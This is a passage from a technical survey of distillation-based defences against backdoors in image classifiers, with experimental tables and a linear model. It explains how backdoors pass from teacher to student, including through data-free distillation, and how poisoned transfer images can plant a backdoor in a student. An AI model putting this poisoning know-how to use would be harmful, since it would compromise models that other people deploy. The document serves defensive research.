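Some failures come from tests of a reduced version of the method. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) tests frozen vision transformers, where the user trains only prompts, a small set of added input vectors. The defender had 1,000 clean images and could match attention only at the input embedding layer. The ASR of the paper's new attack stayed above 96% in all cases, while the ASR of older attacks fell lower under the same restricted defence. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* also applied the method only partially, repairing just the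 image encoder of a vision-language model.

The method did better in *Invisibility Cloak* (2024), which describes an attack on networks that locate people's joints in images. Attention distillation preserved nearly all of the network's ordinary performance and greatly weakened the backdoor without eliminating it. *Invisibility Cloak* criticises the defence for requiring two networks to be trained and for taking its clean images from the original training data, where a defender may not be able to tell them from poisoned ones. The training needs only modest compute when ten epochs on a small clean set are enough. The need for trustworthy data is a more serious problem, and it also applies to fine-tuning on a clean set.

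### Whether a low ASR means that the backdoor is gone

The ASR measures only the response to the original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for other patterns that might activate the same backdoor in networks repaired by attention distillation. For each image, they searched for pixel changes that lead to the target class and shift the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger did, with no pixel changing by more than an eighth of the brightness range. After the repair, the original trigger had an ASR of 7% to 10%, which by their way of counting is no higher than in a ten-class network without a backdoor, but the search still succeeded on 63% to 85% of the images. Wu and colleagues provide weaker evidence that the repair is mild. On clean images, small changes to a distilled network's weights still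 hardly affected its loss, while some other defences made the loss much more sensitive to such changes.

The search results do not prove that the backdoor survived, because suitable pixel changes can also push an image classifier without a backdoor towards a chosen class. Abad and colleagues include the feature direction in the search to address this problem, but a search that rewards movement in that direction may find such movement in any network. Running the same search on a network that never had a backdoor would help settle the question. If it succeeded on far fewer than 63% of the images, that would be good evidence that attention distillation had stopped the original trigger from activating the backdoor but left much of the backdoor in place.

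## Copying a backdoored teacher into a new student on clean data

A new student learns to reproduce the backdoored network's output probabilities on clean inputs. These probabilities closely resemble those of a clean network, so the student should learn the ordinary task without the backdoor.

Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed this defence for image classifiers in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*. Unlike neural attention distillation, it needs no labels for the clean images, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs instead. Yoshida and Fujino report that the distilled network performs as well as one that never had a backdoor.

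### Finding the poisoned training images

If the defender also has the training set that the attacker tampered with, the student can help identify the poisoned images, as Yoshida and Fujino describe in *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* and *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by using Knowledge Distillation*. The defender classifies every training image with both networks and treats an image as suspect if their predictions differ. When an image contains the trigger, the backdoored network predicts the target class, while a student without the backdoor predicts what the image shows.

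The student's ordinary mistakes also cause disagreements. If 5,000 of 50,000 training images contain the trigger and the two networks disagree on 10% of the rest, the comparison flags 4,500 clean images along with the poisoned ones. But if the teacher's answers on those clean images are spread evenly over ten classes, each class gets only about 450 of them, so the target class stands out with about 5,450 flagged images. With only 50 poisoned images, the target class would hardly stand out.

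The comparison will probably also miss many poisoned images whose labels are correct, as in the SIG and Refool attacks. These images belong to the target class, so both networks can give the same answer.

### A linear model of the trigger

A linear model shows why copying can work. Let a network compute one score for the target class from the ordinary features $x$ of an image and a single trigger feature $b$, which is 1 when the trigger is present. The teacher's and student's scores are

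$$s_T = w_T\cdot x + v_T\,b, \qquad s_S = w_S\cdot x + v_S\,b$$

The teacher's weight $v_T$ is large, and that weight is the backdoor. If the student minimises half the squared difference between the scores, averaged over the transfer set, the derivative for its own trigger weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_S} = \mathbb{E}\big[(s_S - s_T)\,b\big]$$

When $b$ is zero in every transfer input, this derivative is zero and $v_S$ stays at its starting value. That value is close to zero for a fresh student and equal to $v_T$ for a copy of the backdoored network, so the copy keeps the whole backdoor however long it trains. Correct labels don't help, because they change the error, which is still multiplied by $b = 0$.

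For example, suppose $v_T = 10$, and the teacher and a new student with $v_S = 0$ both give a clean image a score of −2. Adding the trigger raises the teacher's score to 8 but leaves the student's at −2.

The result changes if clean images contain a little of the trigger feature, such as a texture that resembles it. Suppose that $b$ is uncorrelated with the other features and that the student has already learned the ordinary weights. The derivative is then $(v_S - v_T)\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]$. Starting from zero, after $n$ updates at learning rate $\eta$, the student has learned this share of the teacher's trigger weight:

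$$\frac{v_S}{v_T} = 1 - \big(1 - \eta\,\mathbb{E}[b^2]\big)^n$$

A faint resemblance to the trigger in some clean images delays the transfer but does not prevent it. If one clean image in ten has $b = 0.1$ and the rest have $b = 0$, then $\mathbb{E}[b^2]$ is 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.1, the student has about 10% of the backdoor weight after 1,000 updates, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000.

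Without any leak, $v_S = 0$ and $v_S = v_T$ give the same loss. Training on clean inputs therefore doesn't determine how the student behaves on inputs with the trigger, which depends instead on its starting weights. The backdoor is likely to be removed when the student starts from fresh weights and the trigger resembles nothing in the clean data, but a perfect match with the teacher on clean inputs never guarantees removal. An attacker may also build a teacher whose outputs on clean inputs pass the backdoor to the student.

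Real image networks also rarely have a feature that is exactly zero on all clean images. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a checkerboard in the corner may also respond to a fence or a striped shirt elsewhere.

### Resetting only some of the weights

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, tested a student that started out partly copied from the teacher and partly random. They copied the backdoored network, a ResNet-18, and replaced about 20% of its weights with random ones, rising from 1% in the first blocks of layers to 27% in the last two. They then distilled the original network into this partly randomized copy for 100 epochs, using 2,500 clean images without labels.

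The table gives averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blend, clean-label, SIG, WaNet and one whose trigger varies from image to image. Fine-tuning and attention distillation used the same number of images, with labels.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.18% | 92.74% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% | 91.98% |
| Neural attention distillation | 11.26% | 91.82% |
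| Partial reset and distillation | 3.74% | 91.59% |

Most of the partial reset's advantage comes from the clean-label attack, where it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.81%, compared with 52.74% for attention distillation and 97.14% for fine-tuning. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, the partial reset left an average ASR of 0.54%, compared with 31.83% for attention distillation.

The linear model would not predict this, because resetting a fifth of its weights would leave about four fifths of the backdoor. In a deep network, however, the trigger's effect has to pass through many layers. Damage to some of them may block it, and training on clean images would then do little to restore it.

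The results depend on which layers lose their weights. When Pang and colleagues reset more of the early layers and less of the late ones, average ASR was even lower, at 2.11%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.30%. Early layers detect simple features that the whole task depends on, and the student could not easily relearn them from the teacher's outputs alone.

WaNet, which warps the image slightly, was the exception. The partial reset left an ASR of 9.86%, while attention distillation left 1.03%. With 5,000 images instead of 2,500, the ASR rose to 16.67%. A leak would explain the rise, since twice as many images over the same number of epochs means twice as many updates.

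Consistent with this explanation, the ASR for WaNet dropped to 3.16% when the student learned only the teacher's top class for each image, while the other five results changed by about half a percentage point or less. The teacher's smaller probabilities on clean images seem to carry part of the WaNet backdoor. They also help with the ordinary task, since average accuracy was about one point lower without them.

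### Ten attacks and a fresh student

Hong and colleagues tested a student that started with none of the teacher's weights. The teacher was a WRN-16-2 and the student a WRN-16-1, less than a third of the teacher's size. The transfer set was 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, or 20% of the training data.

| Attack | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
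| BadNets, grid | 92.1% | 74.6% | 99.9% | 4.3% |
| BadNets, square | 93.4% | 76.2% | 97.8% | 9.1% |
| Blend | 93.9% | 78.0% | 99.7% | 4.3% |
| Clean-label | 91.2% | 69.4% | 94.3% | 2.1% |
| SIG | 90.5% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 square | 93.4% | 72.9% | 98.7% | 1.7% |
| Trojan, 8 × 8 square | 93.7% | 72.6% | 99.6% | 17.8% |
| Trojan, watermark | 93.8% | 77.5% | 100% | 11.1% |
| Invisible, $l_2$ | 93.9% | 77.2% | 100% | 1.2% |
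| Invisible, $l_0$ | 92.4% | 79.2% | 99.6% | 3.7% |
| Average | 92.8% | 75.5% | 98.7% | 5.5% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that distillation on clean images does not transfer backdoors. The table supports this conclusion for most of these attacks. A network with 75.5% accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly across the other classes would have an ASR of about 2.7%, and seven of the ten students have an ASR of 4.3% or lower.

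The results for the 8 × 8 square and the watermark are less clear. The square covers a sixteenth of the image and could cause mistakes simply by hiding part of it. The watermark's ASR was only 5.3% when Hong and colleagues used a different teacher, so the 11.1% may depend on the particular network.

A useful control would be a student distilled from a backdoor-free teacher on clean data and tested with the same triggers. Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, using other networks and a small white patch as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the patch made the student classify 3% to 4% of deer as frogs. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it made a small vision transformer student classify up to 39% of Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. An ASR of 17.8% is therefore weak evidence of transfer on its own.

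### The loss of accuracy and training without a teacher

Hong and colleagues' student networks lost between 13.1 and 21.8 percentage points of clean accuracy, with an average of 17.3. The smaller architecture explains little of this loss, since Zagoruyko and Komodakis got about 91% accuracy from a WRN-16-1 trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. More likely, 10,000 images are too few to teach a new student the whole task. Pang and colleagues' partly reset networks lost only 1.15 points with a quarter as many images, because they kept most of the teacher's weights.

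On GTSRB, however, the fresh student was slightly more accurate than its teacher (89.8% versus 88.1%) and had an ASR of only 0.3%.

If the clean images have labels, the defender can also train a new network on them without a teacher, and that network won't learn the backdoor. Hong and colleagues' comparison doesn't include such a network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the teacher added. The closest figure is the 61.21% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for a WRN-16-1 trained from scratch, but they used only 2,500 images.

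Ma and colleagues varied the weight of the teacher in the loss, from labels only to teacher only. Clean accuracy rose with the teacher's weight on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy was lower with the teacher alone than with labels and teacher weighted equally, falling from 81% to 77% for a ResNet student and from 82% to 67% for a transformer student. In pilot runs of a poisoned version of this experiment, much longer training improved the teacher-only result, so part of the difference probably comes from slower learning.

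Copying the teacher into a new student is most clearly worthwhile when the clean data have no labels or the user needs a smaller network anyway. With a small labelled clean set, repairing the teacher usually keeps far more accuracy than copying it. With a large one, training the student without a teacher may be accurate enough, in which case using a suspect teacher adds risk for little gain.

### Restoring a federated model after removing an attacker

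If a federated learning server later discovers that one client was an attacker, it can subtract that client's contribution, but this usually damages the shared model. Wu, Zhu and colleagues use distillation to repair the damage in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*.

With $N$ clients and $K$ rounds of training, the server starts from the final model $M_K$ and computes

$$M' = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta M_{t,i}$$

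where $\Delta M_{t,i}$ is the attacker's update in round $t$. The factor $1/N$ is there because the server averaged the updates. It has to store only one running sum per client. The damage arises because each client computes its update from the current shared model, so removing one client's updates leaves the later updates of all the others slightly wrong.

The server then uses $M_K$, which still has the backdoor, as the teacher and $M'$ as the student, with clean unlabelled data as the transfer set. In the linear model, subtraction should bring the student's trigger weight near zero while keeping most of what the honest clients contributed. So although the student is not newly initialized, it ideally starts without the backdoor.

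The experiments had ten clients, one of which was the attacker from the first round. The transfer set was as large as one client's data and came from the same source. Each cell gives accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Stage | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, MobileNet | GTSRB, AlexNet | IMDB film reviews, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84.1 / 96.2 | 78.8 / 86.9 | 99.7 / 96.0 | 92.4 / 100 |
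| After subtraction | 32.9 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 91.6 / 5.6 |
| After distillation | 84.8 / 2.2 | 79.4 / 4.4 | 99.2 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
| Retrained | 84.3 / 3.8 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 8.9 |

Distillation brought accuracy back to about its old level, and the attack success rate was no higher than after retraining. For the film reviews, where the trigger was a neutral sentence at the start of the text, subtraction lowered accuracy so little that there was almost nothing to restore.

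Wu, Zhu and colleagues say that subtraction guarantees the complete removal of the backdoor. This assumes the honest clients' updates contain none of it, even though the clients computed those updates from a model that already had it. The ASR of zero after subtraction is poor evidence of removal, because a network with 11.2% accuracy on traffic signs barely works. The results after distillation are better evidence, since they combine a low ASR with normal accuracy.

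The method also depends on identifying the attacker first. *FedQUIT* (2024) criticises the need for stored client updates and a public transfer set, and proposes running distillation on the device of the client that wants to be forgotten, using that client's data. This suits a client that leaves for privacy reasons, but an attacker has no reason to cooperate.

### When the transfer set contains triggers

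All these results assume a transfer set without triggers. If a backdoored teacher processes an image containing the trigger, its output favours the target class, and the student learns to do the same. In the linear model, if 1% of the transfer images contain the full trigger, then $\mathbb{E}[b^2] = 0.01$. At the learning rate used above, the student reaches 63% of the teacher's trigger weight after 1,000 updates.

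Wu, Zhu and colleagues report that their method works as long as fewer than 10% of the transfer inputs contain the trigger. This tolerance is surprisingly high, since the attacks in BackdoorBench poison 0.1% to 10% of the training images. The tolerance probably depends on how long the student trains, so 10% is not a safe limit for other settings.

A teacher without a backdoor protects the student against ordinary poisoning. Ma and colleagues added images with a trigger and false labels to the transfer set. When the student learned from the labels alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100. The ASR fell as the teacher's weight in the loss increased, and it was near zero when the student learned from the teacher alone. The trigger doesn't affect the teacher's outputs, so they contradict the false labels.

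This protection fails if the healthy teacher is wrong about the poisoned images. Ma and colleagues altered images so that the teacher already assigned them to the target class, then added the trigger and kept only those the teacher still misclassified, so the labels and the teacher agreed on the wrong class. With their main type of alteration, the ASR stayed above roughly 80% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100, however much weight training gave the teacher. They measured the ASR on otherwise unaltered images with the trigger added, so the student had learned a backdoor that its teacher did not have.

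Adding a feature to the linear model shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be the alteration that misleads the teacher, and suppose $m$ and $b$ are both 1 in poisoned images and both 0 in clean ones. The teacher has a weight of 10 on $m$ and 0 on $b$. The student matches the teacher on every transfer image as long as its two weights add up to 10. If both start at zero, they receive the same gradient and each ends at 5. The trigger alone then raises the student's score by 5, although it doesn't change the teacher's.

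If the alteration is stronger than the trigger, it takes a larger share of the weight. With $m = 2$ and a teacher weight of 5, the teacher's output is the same as before, but the trigger alone raises the student's score by only 2. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for their weaker results. With one type of alteration, the ASR was only 13% when the labels and the teacher were weighted equally and 6% with the teacher alone, probably because the student relied on the alteration, which was absent from the test images.

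In most of these tests, the attacker altered every image in the source class, such as all the deer. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of that class, or about 1% of the training set, still gave an ASR of around 75%. The ASR also stayed at 99% or higher for students ranging from 11.17 million parameters down to 3.01 million.

Checking labels against the teacher's predictions cannot catch these images, because the labels match the predictions. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose predicted class changes under small transformations, or searching the transfer set for a repeated patch, but they tested neither. The defender therefore has to know where the transfer images came from, even when the teacher has no backdoor.

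## Distillation on synthetic or unrelated images

Many people who download a network have no clean images from the original task, because the training data are private or unavailable. Data-free distillation lets them train a student on synthetic images or on images unrelated to the task.

Hong and colleagues distilled ten backdoored teachers into students using clean images, and the attack success rate (ASR) never exceeded 17.8%. When they applied three methods that use synthetic or unrelated images to the same teachers, between three and eight of the ten backdoors reached the student with an ASR above 90%, depending on the method.

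### Three ways to replace the training data

Zero-Shot Knowledge Transfer (ZSKT), which Micaelli and Storkey published in 2019, trains a generator alongside the student. The generator turns random numbers into images, and training alternates between two updates. One changes the generator so that the teacher $T$ and the student $S$ disagree more about its images:

$$\max_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\big]$$

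Here $P$ stands for the generator and the images it produces. The other update changes the student to reduce the same divergence. Once the student matches the teacher on one kind of image, the generator can increase the divergence only by producing another kind. The student therefore has to match the teacher over more and more of the input space.

Model inversion works backwards from the teacher to images like those in its training set. It starts from random images and adjusts them using the teacher's gradients. *Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) describes the two usual terms. The class term rewards images that the teacher confidently assigns to a chosen class. The other term uses the means and variances that batch normalisation layers store during training, and in its common form it is

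$$L_{\text{bn}} = \sum_l \Big( \big\|\mu_l(x) - \bar\mu_l\big\|_2 + \big\|\sigma^2_l(x) - \bar\sigma^2_l\big\|_2 \Big)$$

where the bars mark the stored values for layer $l$ and the other symbols are the same statistics for the current batch of synthetic images. A low value means that the synthetic images activate each layer about as strongly as the training images did. Plain inversion tends to produce near-duplicates, so *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021), known as CMI, also pushes the images to differ from one another. Like ZSKT, CMI rewards disagreement between teacher and student.

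A user can also distil without a generator. *The Augmented Image Prior* (2021) cuts one picture into many patches, alters them heavily and distils the teacher on them. Its CIFAR-10 students reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.26% when they learned from the original training images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.8% and 78.06%. Hong and colleagues used 10,000 patches of one picture and pasted a piece of another patch into each.

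### Why a search for disagreement can recreate the trigger

Suppose a task has two classes and the attacker's target is the second. A partly trained student gives an image the probabilities (0.8, 0.2), and the teacher gives it (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.04$$

Now add the trigger. The student doesn't have the backdoor, so its output stays the same, while the teacher's changes to (0.01, 0.99):

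$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.8} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.2} \approx 1.54$$

The image with the trigger scores about 40 times as high on the generator's objective as the one without it. The teacher's gradients point towards the trigger, so the generator can learn to produce it without being given examples.

The linear model from the previous section shows when this matters most. Once the student has learned the ordinary weights, half the squared difference between the two scores is

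$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v_T - v_S)^2\, b^2$$

where $b$ is the strength of the trigger feature in the image, and $v_T$ and $v_S$ are the teacher's and student's weights on it. With $v_T = 10$ and $v_S = 0$, an image with a faint trace of the trigger ($b = 0.1$) scores 0.5, and one with the full trigger scores 50. The backdoor is then the only disagreement left. However, the slope is zero at $b = 0$, so the search needs some faint resemblance to start from. The images that it finds then enter the transfer set and pass the backdoor to the student.

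Hong and colleagues make a similar argument for networks in general. The argument shows that the search may produce a pattern close to the trigger, but not how often, because a real generator can also increase the disagreement in many harmless ways.

When the chosen class is the attacker's target, the class term alone could also lead inversion to recreate the trigger, because adding the trigger is an easy way to make the teacher confident. The stored statistics may not prevent this, because 10% of the images used to train Hong and colleagues' teachers contained the trigger and influenced those statistics too.

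### How unrelated images pass on a backdoor

The patches of a single picture are fixed before distillation starts, so the teacher cannot make them more like the trigger. Distilling on them still transferred the BadNets grid with an ASR of 99.6% and the Trojan watermark, a faint pattern over the whole image, with an ASR of 100%. The backdoor must have reached the student through the teacher's outputs on these patches.

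Hong and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images fall in regions where the teacher does not clearly favour any ordinary class, and that some of them activate the same neurons as the trigger. For those images, the teacher gives the target class a higher probability, and the student learns to associate that class with whatever they share with the trigger.

To test this, they trained a simple classifier to detect the trigger from the teacher's logits alone, using 9,000 CIFAR-10 images with the trigger and 10,000 without. When applied to the patches, the classifier flagged three to four times as many for the Trojan watermark, which transfers, as for the invisible $l_0$ trigger, which doesn't. The comparison covers only two triggers, and the same test on synthetic images gave no clear pattern. The test also cannot distinguish an image that activates the backdoor from one that the teacher assigns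 to the target class for ordinary reasons.

Pang and colleagues repeated their repair of CIFAR-10 networks, which uses partly reset students, with three sets of unrelated images: traffic signs from GTSRB, photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and a more varied set of 20,000 photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They averaged the results over six attacks.

| Transfer images | Average ASR | Clean accuracy | Highest ASR |
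|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 91.59% | 9.86% (WaNet) |
| Traffic signs | 17.99% | 82.59% | 83.89% (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.32% | 91.06% | 61.75% (Blend) |
| Varied ImageNet set | 9.71% | 91.99% | 22.60% (WaNet) |

These students kept about four fifths of the backdoored weights, so some of the ASR could come from those weights. But the students in the CIFAR-10 row had the same reset, so the choice of images accounts for most of the difference. Pang and colleagues suspect that photographs from the internet contain slight noise similar to the triggers of Blend, SIG and WaNet. For these three attacks, the ASR rose with the number of images used from either photograph set, which is consistent with each additional image transferring a little more of the backdoor.

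The Blend backdoor transferred even when the student learned only the teacher's top class for each Tiny ImageNet photograph. The ASR was 69.48%, slightly higher than with the full probabilities. The teacher therefore probably ranked the target class first for photographs that contained no trigger. With the total fixed at 2,000, the ASR tended to fall as the photographs covered more classes.

### Which backdoors transferred

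The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for ZSKT on CIFAR-10, with the same teachers and student architecture as in their test on clean images. The last two columns give the results with a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation.

| Trigger | ASR, ZSKT | Accuracy, ZSKT | ASR, with defence | Accuracy, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 96.9% | 71.9% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 square | 96.8% | 80.9% | 33.3% | 71.7% |
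| Trojan, watermark | 93.9% | 82.7% | 22.5% | 78.2% |
| Blend | 74.4% | 77.0% | 23.1% | 71.5% |
| Trojan, 8 × 8 square | 57.2% | 80.5% | 9.3% | 75.2% |
| BadNets, square | 37.8% | 80.8% | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Clean-label | 17.5% | 76.8% | 10.2% | 67.4% |
| Invisible, $l_0$ | 8.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Invisible, $l_2$ | 0.3% | 82.0% | 1.9% | 70.7% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 72.2% |
| Average | 48.3% | 78.3% | 10.3% | 72.3% |

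Without the defence, three backdoors transferred almost completely and three partly. The four at the bottom had little or no effect on the student. Hong and colleagues attribute such failures to triggers that cover the whole image rather than a small region, and name SIG, the invisible $l_2$ trigger and the clean-label attack as examples. They add that the teacher's soft outputs smooth out the adversarial noise that the clean-label attack depends on. The spread of the trigger can be only part of the explanation, because Blend and the Trojan watermark also cover the whole image and transferred with ASRs of 74.4% and 93.9%.

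Whether a backdoor transfers also depends on the data set. With teachers trained on traffic signs, every backdoor that Hong and colleagues tested reached the student through ZSKT. They point out that traffic signs have simpler features than CIFAR-10 photographs and vary less within each class, which may leave more of the network's capacity for the trigger.

In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) independently found the same risk in ResNet-18 networks. They distilled teachers backdoored with many patch triggers, using generated images on which teacher and student disagreed. The students' ASR averaged 50% and reached 98%, with no obvious pattern in which triggers transferred. Distillation on inverted images gave similar results.

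In Hong and colleagues' tests, a deeper teacher passed on less of its backdoor. When they replaced the 16-layer teacher with the 40-layer WRN-40-2, the ASR after ZSKT dropped from 96.9% to 4.6% for the BadNets grid and from 93.9% to 54.5% for the Trojan watermark. Both students were also more accurate, at 84.2% and 87.6%. The published table lists the deeper teacher as a WRN-16-2, but the teacher's accuracy and the accompanying discussion suggest it was the WRN-40-2. Hong and colleagues suggest that deeper, over-parameterised teachers may pass on clean knowledge more reliably.

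This comparison covers two pairs of teachers, and another of their tests had a different result. When a ResNet-34 trained on photographs of faces was distilled into a ResNet-18, the watermark's ASR reached 88.6% after 10,000 epochs. Depth evidently doesn't guarantee protection, and long training may undo any protection it gives.

### Detecting suspicious inputs by shuffling channels

Hong and colleagues' defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD), first tries to keep trigger-like images from influencing the student. It relies on the earlier observation, from work on detecting backdoors, that a trigger strongly activates a few channels in the deep layers, while an ordinary image moderately activates many. Randomly reordering the channels therefore ruins the prediction for most ordinary images but often leaves the response to the trigger intact.

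The defender makes a copy $\tilde T$ of the teacher and shuffles the channels in its last five convolutional layers. Each image then gets a score:

$$s(x) = \log D_{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means shuffling hardly changed the output, which makes the image suspicious. For an image with the trigger, suppose the teacher outputs (0.01, 0.99) and its shuffled copy outputs (0.05, 0.95). The divergence is about 0.04 and the score is −3.2. For an ordinary image, the outputs might be (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), with a divergence of 0.51 and a score of −0.7. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, a randomly chosen clean image scored higher than a randomly chosen image with the trigger 98.4% of the time.

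For ZSKT and CMI, ABD changes what the generator maximises:

$$\max_P\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)) + \alpha\,\phi(x)\, D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,\tilde T(x)\big)\Big]$$

The switch $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the teacher and its shuffled copy predict the same class and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term. When the predictions match, this term trains the generator to make the two models' outputs differ, which moves it away from patterns that work like triggers.

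Patches of a real picture are fixed, so ABD changes their weight in the student's loss instead:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\Big(1 - \phi(x) + \frac{\phi(x)}{\alpha}\Big)\, D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\Big]$$

An unsuspicious patch has a weight of 1 and a suspicious one has a weight of $1/\alpha$, or 0.1 if $\alpha$ is 10. Hong and colleagues chose to reduce the weight of suspicious patches rather than discard them because a smaller transfer set could lead to overfitting. Some harmless images also keep their predicted class after shuffling, so the student learns less from them too. This probably explains part of the loss of accuracy.

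Only some random shuffles work. To choose one without access to clean or poisoned examples, the defender runs ordinary data-free distillation, saves some of the images and computes their scores. If the set includes trigger-like images, the scores should have a long lower tail. ABD accepts a shuffle when more than 2% of the scores are more than three standard deviations below the mean, compared with about 0.13% in a normal distribution. In Hong and colleagues' tests, 22% of shuffles passed. The defender gives up after eight failed attempts, which at that rate would happen about 14% of the time if the attempts were independent.

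### Searching for a trigger in the student

When shuffling fails or costs too much accuracy, ABD adds a step near the end of training, which Hong and colleagues call self-retrospection. It looks for a single small perturbation $\delta$ that changes the student's outputs on most images, then trains the student to ignore it:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(S(x_i\,|\,\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta\,|\,\theta)\big)$$

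Here $\theta$ denotes the student's weights and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation. If the backdoor has transferred to the student, its trigger is a good candidate for $\delta$, since it changes the prediction for almost any image. The search for $\delta$ usually takes ten steps. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ also accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with $\theta$. Training adds this gradient to the ordinary distillation gradient for the last 800 batches of ZSKT, or the last three epochs of the other two methods.

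In their experiments, Hong and colleagues used this step when shuffling lowered clean accuracy by more than 5%. A defender without any data from the task cannot measure clean accuracy and would have to guess whether the step is needed.

### What the defence achieved

With ZSKT, ABD lowered the average ASR from 48.3% to 10.3%. The BadNets grid almost stopped working, but the Trojan watermark and Blend still worked on more than a fifth of the images, and the 3 × 3 Trojan square on a third. On traffic signs, ABD reduced the ASR of the BadNets grid from 99.5% to 13.0%.

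For the other two ways of replacing the training data, Hong and colleagues report two triggers each:

| Method and trigger | ASR | ASR with ABD | Accuracy | Accuracy with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI, Trojan watermark | 99.0% | 8.0% | 89.1% | 79.8% |
| CMI, BadNets square | 95.9% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 83.2% |
| One picture, Trojan watermark | 100% | 21.8% | 82.3% | 62.3% |
| One picture, BadNets grid | 99.6% | 14.5% | 79.8% | 78.2% |

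CMI produces more realistic images than ZSKT, and its students were the most accurate with and without the defence, but both backdoors still transferred to them almost completely. Hong and colleagues report that the defence reduced the accuracy of CMI's students by 5.1 and 9.3 points on the two triggers, and that of ZSKT's students by 2.9 and 4.5 points, yet they say that CMI gave up the least accuracy in return for a lower ASR.

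An ablation separates the effects of ABD's two parts. Hong and colleagues did not select a good shuffle for this test, in order to expose failures of shuffling. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| ZSKT with | BadNets, grid | Trojan, watermark |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.7 / 87.8 | 82.7 / 93.9 |
| Shuffling only | 67.2 / 0.3 | 79.0 / 57.0 |
| Search only | 68.3 / 76.2 | 79.7 / 44.1 |
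| Both | 68.3 / 0.7 | 78.2 / 22.5 |

Shuffling alone was enough against the BadNets grid, and the search added nothing. Against the watermark, shuffling and the search each removed some of the backdoor, and combining them worked best. Hong and colleagues attribute the search's weak result against the grid to the trigger's limited strength in that student, where the search instead found other perturbations that changed the outputs more.

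ABD lowered accuracy by an average of six percentage points in the ZSKT experiments. This loss brought no benefit when the backdoor had not transferred. For the invisible $l_2$ trigger, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.7% and the ASR rose from 0.3% to 1.9%. With the deeper teacher and the BadNets grid, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.9% and the ASR rose from 4.6% to 10.7%. A user who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether ABD is needed.

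### Removing patches throughout training

Yan and colleagues also search for triggers in the student, but they do so during the whole of distillation. Their method, DHBE, is a data-free repair: the student starts with the backdoored teacher's weights. One generator produces images $x$ on which teacher and student disagree, and another produces small patches $p$ that change the student's output when placed at a random position. The student minimises

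$$\big\|T(x) - S(x)\big\|_1 + \lambda\,\big\|S(x) - S(x+p)\big\|_1$$

where $T$ and $S$ are now logits. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher, and the second makes it insensitive to the patches. The patch generator keeps looking for whatever patch currently affects the student most, so the defender doesn't have to reconstruct the trigger beforehand.

DHBE lowered the average ASR of nine patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 87.31% to 1.59%, while accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. In the same tests, neural attention distillation used 2,000 clean images and reached an ASR of 3.60% with an accuracy of 90.62%. The ASR here counts only images that the repaired network classifies correctly without the trigger, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate it. On CIFAR-100, smaller ImageNet photographs and faces, the ASR after DHBE was between 0.01% and 6.49%, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to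 4.2 points.

The loss of accuracy is probably small largely because the student starts from the teacher's weights. This also means the method cannot compress the teacher into a smaller network, which is often the reason for using data-free distillation.

Yan and colleagues then pasted the same trigger into each test image several times. These are the average ASRs over three sizes of BadNets patch:

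| Method | One copy | Four copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.24% | 31.14% | 60.50% |
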